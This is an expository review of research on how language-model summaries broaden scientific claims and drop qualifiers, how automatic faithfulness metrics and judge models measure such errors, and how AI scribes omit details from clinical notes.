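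This is limited evidence against Grawitch's point, because certainty is not the same as breadth, and MDPI journals may differ from *The Lancet*. Thelwall also relied on one model's judgment, reasoning that the question was how models read such claims. A chatbot blocked by a journal's paywall may have only the abstract to work from. If Thelwall's result holds more widely, the chatbot's summary could be faithful to the abstract and still sound more certain than the paper.

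### How readers understand a general claim

How much a change of tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in those two fields. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

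On average, readers rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. This effect of tense supports Peters and Chin-Yee's decision to count it. But the effect was weaker for laypeople than for psychologists and biomedical researchers, the readers most likely to know a study's limits already. Laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply quite widely, and Peters and colleagues warn that using the past tense may not reliably stop them from overgeneralizing.

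Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. They also lowered their ratings for past-tense sentences less than laypeople did, if at all. A model that treats "was" and "is" as nearly equivalent might well swap one for the other in a summary. The experiment did not test this, because the models only rated single sentences.

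### Comparison with human writers

People overstate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts. For each of the 100 full medical articles, they found the expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the 600 model summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

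Odds are the number of summaries with a broad claim divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that broad claims were about five times as common. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, 83% of the models' summaries would have, or 1.7 times as many. The odds ratio also varied widely between models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

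The *Journal Watch* writers were experts writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketers have more reason to exaggerate. Coverage of their own study exaggerated its findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the comparison with experts to Llama and to all 4,900 summaries, though that comparison covered only 600 summaries and no Llama model.

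Models can stay closer to a source's wording than people do. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five models write very short summaries of more than 35,000 abstracts, mostly in biology and medicine, and compared them with summaries by researchers. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33 to 40% for the models. The models' summaries were also harder to read than the abstracts, by the Flesch-Kincaid formula and six others. Lyu and Ke did not measure how broad the claims were, and a summary can reuse most of its source's words but still change the tense, as DeepSeek's sentence on bariatric surgery did.

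The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, sends reporters briefs of 250 to 350 words. Starting in 2023, the team spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write these briefs, using raters who already knew the research. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, described the briefs on the podcast Grammar Girl and the trial in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), an interview on the science-writing blog The Last Word on Nothing.

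ChatGPT summarized papers that the team had already covered, using three prompts that asked for a general summary, a summary that journalists could follow, and a brief that followed the team's own template. The person who wrote the original brief then rated each version from 1 to 5 on whether it was usable and how compelling it was.

The writers therefore knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, which could easily have made their ratings harsher. Eisenstadt chose this design partly because someone who had not read a paper would not notice that a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. The ratings can't establish whether ChatGPT's summaries were worse than the writers' own, but readers can check the errors the writers found against the papers.

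One of these papers, in *Science Advances*, reported that higher body mass index in childhood was correlated with schizophrenia, but that the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". According to Eisenstadt, ChatGPT confused correlation with cause in this way a few times. An editor would have to check the study's methods to catch such an error, which would take up much of the time saved by not writing the summary.

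ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt attributes this to human authors having already interpreted the research. A review may also state its conclusions in general terms, which leaves a summary less room to broaden them.

### Asking for accuracy

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made such errors more common overall in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The instruction raised the odds of a broad claim by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's score rose from 26 to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its score falling from 11 to 4.

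Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then find it harder to avoid the thought, but they stress that they have not tested this idea. Summary length may be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one broad claim, so a longer summary has more chances to qualify. The statistical analysis accounted for the prompt, repeated tests and the model's randomness setting, but not for length. If the accuracy prompt led models to write more, that could explain some of the increase.

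The instruction also doesn't mention scope. A model could treat "dulaglutide is effective" as accurate and omit the 26 weeks. More specific instructions may work better, as with Ayadi and colleagues' request to preserve uncertainty in health records. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. This would improve scores on their measure, but their later work with laypeople suggests it might help readers less.

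The randomness setting, called temperature, had a clearer effect. At temperature 0, a model chooses the most likely next token at each step, while at higher values it chooses less likely tokens more often. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Chatbot users usually cannot change this setting, and summaries from chat websites were about as broad as those at 0.7.

### Whether helpfulness training is the cause

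Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two reasons why newer models might broaden claims more than older ones. New training may disrupt skills a model had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Training for helpfulness may also reward broad claims, if raters prefer confident answers that seem to apply to everyone over precise answers with many conditions.

This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that people rate assertive text more highly. Peters and Chin-Yee also see support for it in ChatGPT-4.5, which broadened claims less than most of the newer models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT-4.5 as a research preview, and Peters and Chin-Yee reason that a model still in development should show less of the effect. But this is a single model, and how much preference training it had received cannot be inferred from the word "preview".

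Their study did not vary training, so it cannot show that training caused the broad summaries. Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, for example, differ in much more than how their developers trained them to be helpful. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on preferences, yet they stayed closest to their sources, so preference training does not necessarily produce broad summaries. It might when the preferences favor broad claims, but testing that would require knowing what each company rewarded.

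Models could also have learned the habit from scientists. Peters and colleagues cite several analyses showing that researchers often use generics even when their samples are small or unrepresentative. In the 2025 study, 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts contained broad claims. A model might change "was" to "is" simply by imitating scientific writing, even if it was never rewarded for pleasing readers.

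The temperature result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation. If training had made broad claims the most likely wording, they should have been at least as common at temperature 0 as at 0.7, but they were less common.

Evidence on which wording people prefer is mixed. Peters and colleagues asked participants which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who chose one, 64% picked "this study suggests" and only 6% picked the bare generic, which many criticized as overconfident. But when the same people rated separate conclusions, they found the hedged versions slightly less credible than the generics. A rater might therefore endorse caution in principle but still give a cautious summary a lower score.

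ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of runs. In one answer, it wrote that hedging can "dilute the message" and make the text harder for non-experts to understand. This is close to the motive Peters and Chin-Yee propose, but a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its choice. DeepSeek chose the generic in 4% of runs, although the earlier DeepSeek model had broadened the claims in many abstracts.

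A direct test could use Zahraei and colleagues' method of repeating only the preference stage of training with different pairs. In each pair, the preferred summary would keep the dose, the population and the length of the trial, and the rejected one would omit them. Any change in how the model summarized new abstracts would then come from the preferences.

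## How faithfulness is measured automatically

Checking a text by hand is slow. In a study by Trienes and colleagues, linguists took a median of 22 minutes per abstract to look for information lost in GPT-4's simplifications. Developers who want to compare ten models on thousands of texts, or test one model after every change in its training, therefore rely on programs that calculate a score. The oldest programs compare the new text with a version that a person wrote, while newer ones compare it with the source.

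### Word overlap

ROUGE counts the words, or runs of words, that a new text shares with a reference text, usually a human-written summary. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, commonly measures the share of the reference's words that also appear in the new text. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Word overlap between two texts is weak evidence that they mean the same thing. Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet daily. If you have kidney disease, take half a tablet", which has 13 words.

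| New text | Reference words matched | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily. If you have kidney disease, take two tablets. | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| People with kidney problems need half a tablet a day; everyone else needs one. | 5 of 13 | 38% |

The higher-scoring text states a dose for patients with kidney disease that is four times the correct one, while the other text is correct but loses points for its wording.

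When researchers use the source as the reference, ROUGE mostly measures copying. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) used ROUGE and similar scores as a stand-in for hallucination, meaning content that the source doesn't support. They had six models summarize eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. Repeating one or two of an abstract's sentences in the prompt raised the summaries' word overlap with the abstract, even when the sentences were chosen at random. Jaaouine and King conclude that prompts could affect hallucination, but a model can raise word overlap just by copying the repeated sentences.

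BERTScore, a later alternative, compares numerical representations of the words, so it can give credit for a synonym. It still misses some paraphrases. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert and a model making the same point about a trial's placebo group. The model's version was much longer, and the pair scored −0.18.

### SARI and the missing confidence intervals

SARI is the standard score for simplification. It compares the new text with both the source and a human reference, and checks whether the model added, kept and deleted the same words as the human writer. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, gives it as the average of three parts:

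SARI = ( *F*(add) + *F*(keep) + *F*(delete) ) / 3

Each *F* combines precision and recall. For deletion, precision is the share of the model's deletions that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's deletions that also appear in the model's output. *F* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

Condrey's paper describes an entry to SimpleText, a contest in which teams simplify medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses evidence on treatments. Cochrane publishes plain language summaries of its reviews, which serve as the human standard. According to Condrey, the writers of these summaries replace jargon, keep the numbers of studies and participants, and remove statistics in parentheses. Condrey prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to do the same, giving confidence intervals as the first example of what to remove.

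A made-up sentence shows how SARI scores that choice: "The treatment reduced deaths (risk ratio 0.20, 95% CI 0.12 to 0.32)." The figures come from an example Condrey gave the model. They mean that the treated group had a fifth of the other group's risk of death, and the data are compatible with a ratio from about an eighth to a third.

Suppose the reference is "The treatment reduced deaths." A model that copies the full sentence keeps 12 words, 4 of which are in the reference. Counting single words, its precision for keeping is 4/12 and its recall is 4/4, so *F*(keep) is 0.5. It deletes none of the 8 words missing from the reference, so *F*(delete) is 0. A model that removes the parenthesis scores 1 on both. A third model might write that the treatment probably cut deaths by between two thirds and seven eighths. That keeps the information in everyday words, but the added words don't raise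 its score because the reference doesn't contain them.

Condrey's entry scored 47.43 out of 100, the highest of any system that worked sentence by sentence. Condrey reports no version without the rule about statistics, so its contribution to the score is unknown. The rule is defensible, because few patients could use a confidence interval and Cochrane's writers can express doubt in words, such as "uncertain", which is on Condrey's list of words typical of their summaries. But the prompt also told the model not to add explanations or new information, which made it hard for the model to replace the interval with a phrase about how certain the result is.

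SARI penalizes cuts that go far beyond the reference. Condrey's second entry used Llama 3.3 70B to simplify whole abstracts and shrank them to 28% of their original length, which Condrey considers too short to preserve the facts. Its SARI score was 43.96, only 3.5 points lower than the first entry's, but the two are hard to compare directly because they used different models on different tasks.

SARI therefore depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the reference. If that person dropped an exception, a model loses points for keeping it. Good references are also scarce. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) has expert-edited references for 47 of its 1,000 texts. It acknowledges that SARI and BERTScore do not adequately measure whether a simplification keeps the facts right.

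### Two shares

Comparing the new text directly with its source removes the need for a reference. The comparison can run in either direction, and each direction gives its own score. If *S*, *G* and *I* again stand for the source's facts, the new text's facts and the important facts, then

support = | *G* ∩ *S* | / | *G* |

retention = | *S* ∩ *I* ∩ *G* | / | *S* ∩ *I* |

where the bars mean "the number of". Support is the share of the new text's claims that the source backs up. Retention is the share of the source's important facts that the new text keeps.

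A leaflet might say, "Take one tablet daily with food. If you have kidney disease, take half a tablet and have a blood test every month." It contains four important facts: the usual dose, the instruction to take it with food, the lower dose for people with kidney disease, and their monthly blood test. Here are the scores for two short versions.

| New text | Support | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily with food. | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
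| Take one tablet daily, or half a tablet if you have kidney disease. | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

The first version drops the exception but still gets a perfect score for support. Only its retention score reflects the omission. Retention counts every important fact equally, so the score doesn't measure how much the missing fact matters. The second version gets the same scores, although only the first could lead someone to take a double dose.

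Ayadi and colleagues used both measures for their health summaries, reporting them as error rates: the share of claims without support and the share of important fields left out. They could calculate the second because their sources were structured records, with fixed fields such as sleep, symptoms and resting heart rate. A contract or a trial report has no such list, so someone has to decide what belongs in *I* before a program can count it. This is one reason support is measured much more often.

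### Entailment and single claims

To calculate either share, a program must determine whether one text supports another. An entailment model classifies one text as following from the other, contradicting it, or doing neither. SummaC, a widely used tool, applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results. AlignScore divides the source into chunks, finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the summary, and averages the scores of those matches.

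Scoring by the best match misses exceptions stated in other chunks. "Take one tablet daily" matches the leaflet's first sentence perfectly. If the sentence about kidney disease is in another chunk, as it might be in a long leaflet, it doesn't affect the score. But a careful reader of the whole leaflet could reasonably say that it does not support "Take one tablet daily" as advice for everyone.

A long sentence may also combine a true claim with a false one, so many newer methods have a language model split the text into single claims and check each separately. Ayadi and colleagues caution that these checks depend heavily on splitting the text consistently. In the leaflet example, counting the lower dose and the blood test as one fact would raise retention from 50% to 67% with no change in either text. Splitting can also separate a claim from its qualifier. If "aspirin cut heart attacks in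 patients over 50" is split into separate claims about heart attacks and the patients' age, a summary that leaves out the age still seems to have kept the main finding.

Trienes and colleagues ran the check in reverse to look for omissions. They split the original abstract into single facts and used an entailment model to check each one against the simplified text. They counted a fact as lost if the simplified text neither implied nor contradicted it. A language model then wrote questions about the lost facts, and experts compared these with the questions that the linguists had written about the losses they found.

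The reversed check at least partly recovered 43% of the linguists' questions. GPT-4, given only instructions and an example, recovered about 32%. But the reversed check also produced 16.5 questions per abstract, compared with 9.6 from two linguists together, and the simplified text already answered about a quarter of the check's questions. An editor who relied on it would miss over half of the losses that the linguists noticed and spend time on information that was not lost.

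Ayadi and colleagues warn that their omission score can raise the same kind of false alarm by penalizing a summary that conveys the information in different words. They measured certainty separately. When a record had missing or unreliable data, they counted a claim about matters such as cycle phase as too definite if it contained no hedge such as "may", "might" or "likely". This would catch "your cycle is irregular", but checking for hedge words can't show whether "likely" is stronger than the record justifies.

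### Questions answered from both texts

Another family of measures works like a reading test. You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, built a measure for medical summaries in everyday language that proceeds as follows:

1. Pick out a key phrase from the new text, such as "one tablet".
2. Write a question that the phrase answers, such as "How much should you take each day?"
3. Discard the question if the new text doesn't clearly answer it.
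4. Find an answer to the question in the source.
5. Compare the two answers. The closer they are, the higher the score.

These steps measure support, because every question is based on something in the new text. "Take one tablet daily with food" can't produce a question about kidney disease. An older measure, QuestEval, also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, so it comes closer to measuring retention. One of those questions could be how much someone with kidney disease should take, which the sentence about the tablet doesn't answer. But a long source can produce hundreds of questions, most of them about details that a good summary should leave out.

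Any step can fail. You and Guo's question generator produced "What can occur over several days?", which is too vague to have one right answer. Some sentences yield no questions, so they go unchecked.

### Explanations that look like inventions

All these methods have trouble with lay language, because a good lay explanation contains information that its source does not. You and Guo had experts label each sentence in 200 of the most readable summaries written for the public, mainly from Cochrane. The experts classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that went beyond simplifying the abstract. About two thirds of those had no matching passage in the abstract, although the studies' own authors wrote them.

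A measure of support that looks only at the source marks all such sentences down, whether they help the reader or mislead. Joseph and colleagues collected both kinds from models' summaries of medical trials:

| Source | Added by the model | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A trial on neck pain in chronic whiplash | Whiplash is "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard" | Correct |
| A trial on removing third molars | They are wisdom teeth | Correct |
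| A study of whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats | Raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" | Wrong |

The last addition presents an open question about rats as a finding about people. The experts judged at least one addition wrong in 31% of GPT-4's 115 summaries.

The method by You and Guo first uses a small model to classify each sentence as a simplification or an explanation. It then checks simplifications against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract together with medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

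A statistic called AUC measured how well the scores separated accurate summaries from altered ones. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so guessing gives 50. With only the abstract to check against, the method reached 94.8 on simplifications but 72.7 on explanations. Adding the reference works raised the result for explanations to 81.0.

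That is an improvement, but it also changes what the program measures, because agreement with a textbook shows factuality rather than faithfulness to the trial. A sentence may be true of a drug in general but wrong about the dose or patients in the study. Sorting the sentences is also difficult. Even the experts agreed only moderately on which ones were explanations (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

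### Judge models and agreement with people

A judge model is a language model that receives the source, the new text and grading instructions. It is the most flexible of these methods because a developer can tell it to grade anything, including support, retention and tone. You and Guo compared two judge models with six other measures, including their own. They used their own collection of human-written summaries and FareBio, a set of summaries that seven language models wrote and people checked sentence by sentence. The table gives AUC values.

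| Measure | Method | Human-written summaries | Model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | Entailment between pairs of words | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| SummaC | Entailment between sentences | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| AlignScore | Best match in the source | 92.5 | 81.0 |
| QuestEval | Questions | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| QAFactEval | Questions | 96.4 | 81.6 |
| PlainQAFact | Questions and reference works | 96.4 | 66.1 |
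| Llama 3.1 | Judge model | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | Judge model | 99.2 | 75.7 |

The rankings nearly reverse between the two columns. GPT-4o and PlainQAFact do best on the human-written summaries and are among the weakest on the others. The difference probably comes largely from how the errors were made. You and Guo created the inaccurate versions of the human-written summaries by having GPT-4o introduce an error into every sentence. Such a text is easy to spot, perhaps especially for the model that wrote the errors. You and Guo acknowledge that these errors may contain telltale signs, although their measure also did well when they made errors by swapping medical terms.

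FareBio contains errors that models made on their own, which is closer to normal use. But it has only 33 inaccurate summaries, and You and Guo consider its labels unreliable. PlainQAFact's score of 66.1 has a 99% confidence interval from 48.8 to 82.1, which includes the score expected from guessing. Both collections also label only the sentences that are present, so a high score in either column doesn't show that a measure can detect omissions.

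Joseph and colleagues' data come closer to testing that. Two senior medical students rated how well 345 summaries conveyed each trial's patients, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and results. They scored each element from 1 to 4, giving a 1 if it was missing. For example, GPT-4's summary of one nutrition study left out the group that had received only general advice, so the reader could not tell what the researchers had compared.

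The automatic scores followed these ratings loosely. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.22 for DAE, 0.35 for AlignScore and 0.41 for both QuestEval and QAFactEval. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.62, or 0.63 when it first listed the key elements of the trial from both texts and then compared the lists. Three smaller judge models were close to useless, with correlations of 0.12 or lower. One of them, Alpaca, gave average ratings below 1 even though the scale started at 1.

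The scores were better at ranking the summarizers. The experts rated Alpaca's summaries highest on average, and so did most of the automatic measures. However, Alpaca mainly copied and deleted, and its summaries were about as hard to read as the abstracts. The experts rated it only slightly higher than GPT-4, at 3.53 to 3.33. On QAFactEval, which runs from 1 to 5, Alpaca scored 3.68 and GPT-4 only 1.98. A developer who relied on that score would conclude that rephrasing had made GPT-4 much less accurate, when the experts saw a modest decline.

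When used as a judge, GPT-4 had the opposite weakness. It often gave high ratings to summaries that the experts considered inaccurate, and some of its explanations missed critical errors.

Newer judges do better, at least at finding unsupported content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested a method called FaithJudge, which shows the judge examples that people have already marked. Its test set, FaithBench, contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 84%. GPT-4o reached 79.5% and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The cases are difficult because FaithBench's creators chose articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. Measuring how well judges notice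 omissions requires a different test, which researchers have run on clinical notes.

### What the leaderboards count

SimpleText 2026 included a second contest, in which teams had to detect errors in models' simplifications. The best system scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, at deciding whether a document contained any error. Condrey's system scored 0.81 on these new texts, down from 0.92 on the texts used during development. The contest recognized five kinds of error, including leaked instructions, repetition and material without a basis in the source. All five concern text that the model should not have written, so a simplification that dropped every exception could pass as free of errors.

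*The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google maintains, has a similar focus when it tests answers based on a supplied document. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't fulfil the user's request, then count an answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The first step gives some protection against evasive or nearly empty answers, but it doesn't count missing facts. An answer that omits the exception for kidney disease might well seem to fulfil a request for a short summary.

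The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries, which it relaunched in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts models to use only the information in the article and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. Its own commercial detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

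At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is dated. A more lasting limitation is that the method only passes or fails each summary on whether the source supports it. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length and refusal rate, but not how many important facts the summaries keep.

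A model can therefore do well on this leaderboard and still leave out what readers need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ranked first, also often dropped critical items in Cahyono's experiment. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiment had models answer questions rather than summarize articles. A hospital choosing a model to shorten discharge letters would need to test, on its own letters, both whether the source supports what the model writes and whether the model keeps the important information.

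## Clinical notes by AI scribes and the omissions that checks miss

An AI scribe drafts a clinician's notes. It records the consultation, transcribes the recording with speech recognition, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note with sections such as the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The clinician then corrects the note and signs it. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* that nearly a third of medical groups had adopted such products by early 2024.

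A clinician reviewing an AI scribe's note already knows the source, unlike a patient reading a simplified leaflet, because the clinician has just taken part in the conversation. British regulators rely on this. A scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device in Great Britain (Fox, Markham and colleagues, *One note in three*, 2026). But the clinician can't find an omission just by reading the note. They have to remember the missing detail, perhaps after seeing several more patients (Biro, Handley and colleagues, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, 2025).

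### What human reviewers found

Biro and colleagues turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Medical residents read them aloud with a researcher playing the patient while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes and graded the notes against lists of key details that experts had prepared. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26% of these details, and omissions made up 76% of the errors. In one consultation, a pregnant patient who had noticed her baby moving less reported an aspirin allergy, and two of the five scribes left the allergy out.

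The error the graders considered most dangerous made a definite plan tentative. A doctor treating a patient for pneumonia with sepsis planned to admit the patient immediately and start a named antibiotic. One scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if the infection was confirmed.

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan had earlier given ChatGPT-4 transcripts of the same 14 consultations (*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, 2024). They counted an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. The two studies' figures are not independent, because they come from the same consultations. Grading against a list of expected details also makes omissions easy to count, since each one leaves a blank.

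Still, other audits also found omissions. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight consultations and found that omissions were the main type of error. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found omissions in the output of all six products they compared, yet rated every product's notes good or excellent, so notes can evidently get a high overall rating even when details are missing.

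### A census of three products

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript 12 times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed those 5,898 separately, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. After a third model settled their disagreements, 618 remained.

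At least one of these verified errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are not counted. A scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided some of those inventions.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 47 distinct errors, since several can describe the same mistake. In one consultation, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Another note gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified. A third recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible. This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

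Other errors misrepresented what happened in the consultation. Two products described physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it. One product repeatedly dropped the diagnosis. When a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but left out the suspected gastroenteritis.

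Omissions made up only 23% of the verified errors, far below their share in the human audits. Much of this difference comes from the strict review, which upheld 24.6% of the suspected inventions but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes more judgment than checking whether a drug appears in the transcript.

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of this strictness on about a fifth of the notes by telling Claude Opus 5 to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It then upheld 79% of the possible errors instead of 9%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. The "one note in three" figure therefore depends on a demanding standard for what counts as an error.

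Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the errors that the panel had verified or rejected. They judged 32 of the 33 verified errors to be real, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. Either the panel was too strict or the clinicians tended to accept any error they were shown.

The results look more alike when researchers count notes with errors instead of individual errors. The census found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. Fox and colleagues say that in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

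The census included no notes by clinicians, so it can't show whether scribes leave out more than people do. A small comparison in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) suggests scribes may leave out less. For 18 appointments, reviewers gave the scribe's notes an average of 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.94 for the clinicians' notes. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy, with 4.83 compared with 4.67.

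### Why a missing fact is hard for a model to find

A hospital that produces thousands of notes a week might use a judge model to check them. The model would need to detect what a note leaves out, but *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were surprisingly bad at this even when given the full original.

Researchers gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. In the opposite test, they inserted lines from Harry Potter and asked the models to find them. Three models, all now out of date, had *F* scores of about 99.5% for the inserted lines and between about 30% and 74% for the missing lines.

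Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to different parts of its input. A model can give weight to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the input. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose sharply. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also showed the models where to look.

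A judge checking a clinical note has a harder task, because the note doesn't reproduce the conversation line by line and much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in it. Nobody can mark the omissions in advance either, since the purpose of the check is to find them.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one error

To test judges on this task, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed notes from which a known fact was certainly missing. They could not simply use the notes that clinicians had written for public collections of consultations. An audit of 98 such notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. So they built their own pairs:

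1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and further model checks looked for mistakes in the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note, producing a clean note that contained the listed facts.
3. They made a copy of the clean note with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lost the main statement of a fact, and in 202 it had something added or altered.
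4. Models from different companies checked the removals, and the researchers discarded 92 pairs in which the removal had failed.

To test the first step, Fox and colleagues ran it on consultations they had written themselves. The model found 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

They then tried eight versions of a judge, covering every combination of three choices. Each version checked either only whether the transcript supported the note or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

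The main measure was how well a judge told the flawed note from its clean twin:

discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(both score the same)

A judge that guesses has a discrimination of 0.5. The best of the eight judge versions gave the note with an omission a lower score in 43% of pairs and an equal score in 41%, so its discrimination was about 0.63, counting ties as half. The other seven did worse, and the lowest was exactly 0.50. On added or altered content, all eight had a discrimination between 0.79 and 0.94.

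Even these results overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, where there is no clean version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, one judge that checked for completeness flagged 40% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the clean notes, so a clinician would soon learn to ignore it.

People may be no worse at spotting omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions and factual errors at similar rates, though only a quarter to a third of each. Reviewing messages is also a different task from checking clinical notes.

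### Why rewording the prompt did little

Fox and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt of a judge that their own company uses would help it catch omissions. The prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting this line did not help. Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised discrimination from 0.52 to 0.56, and the judge caught 26% of the notes with an omission instead of 16%. It wrongly flagged 12% of clean notes under every wording.

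They also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The improvements disappeared on consultations GEPA had not used in its search. In general, changing the prompt changed how many notes the judge flagged but did not make it much better at choosing which ones to flag.

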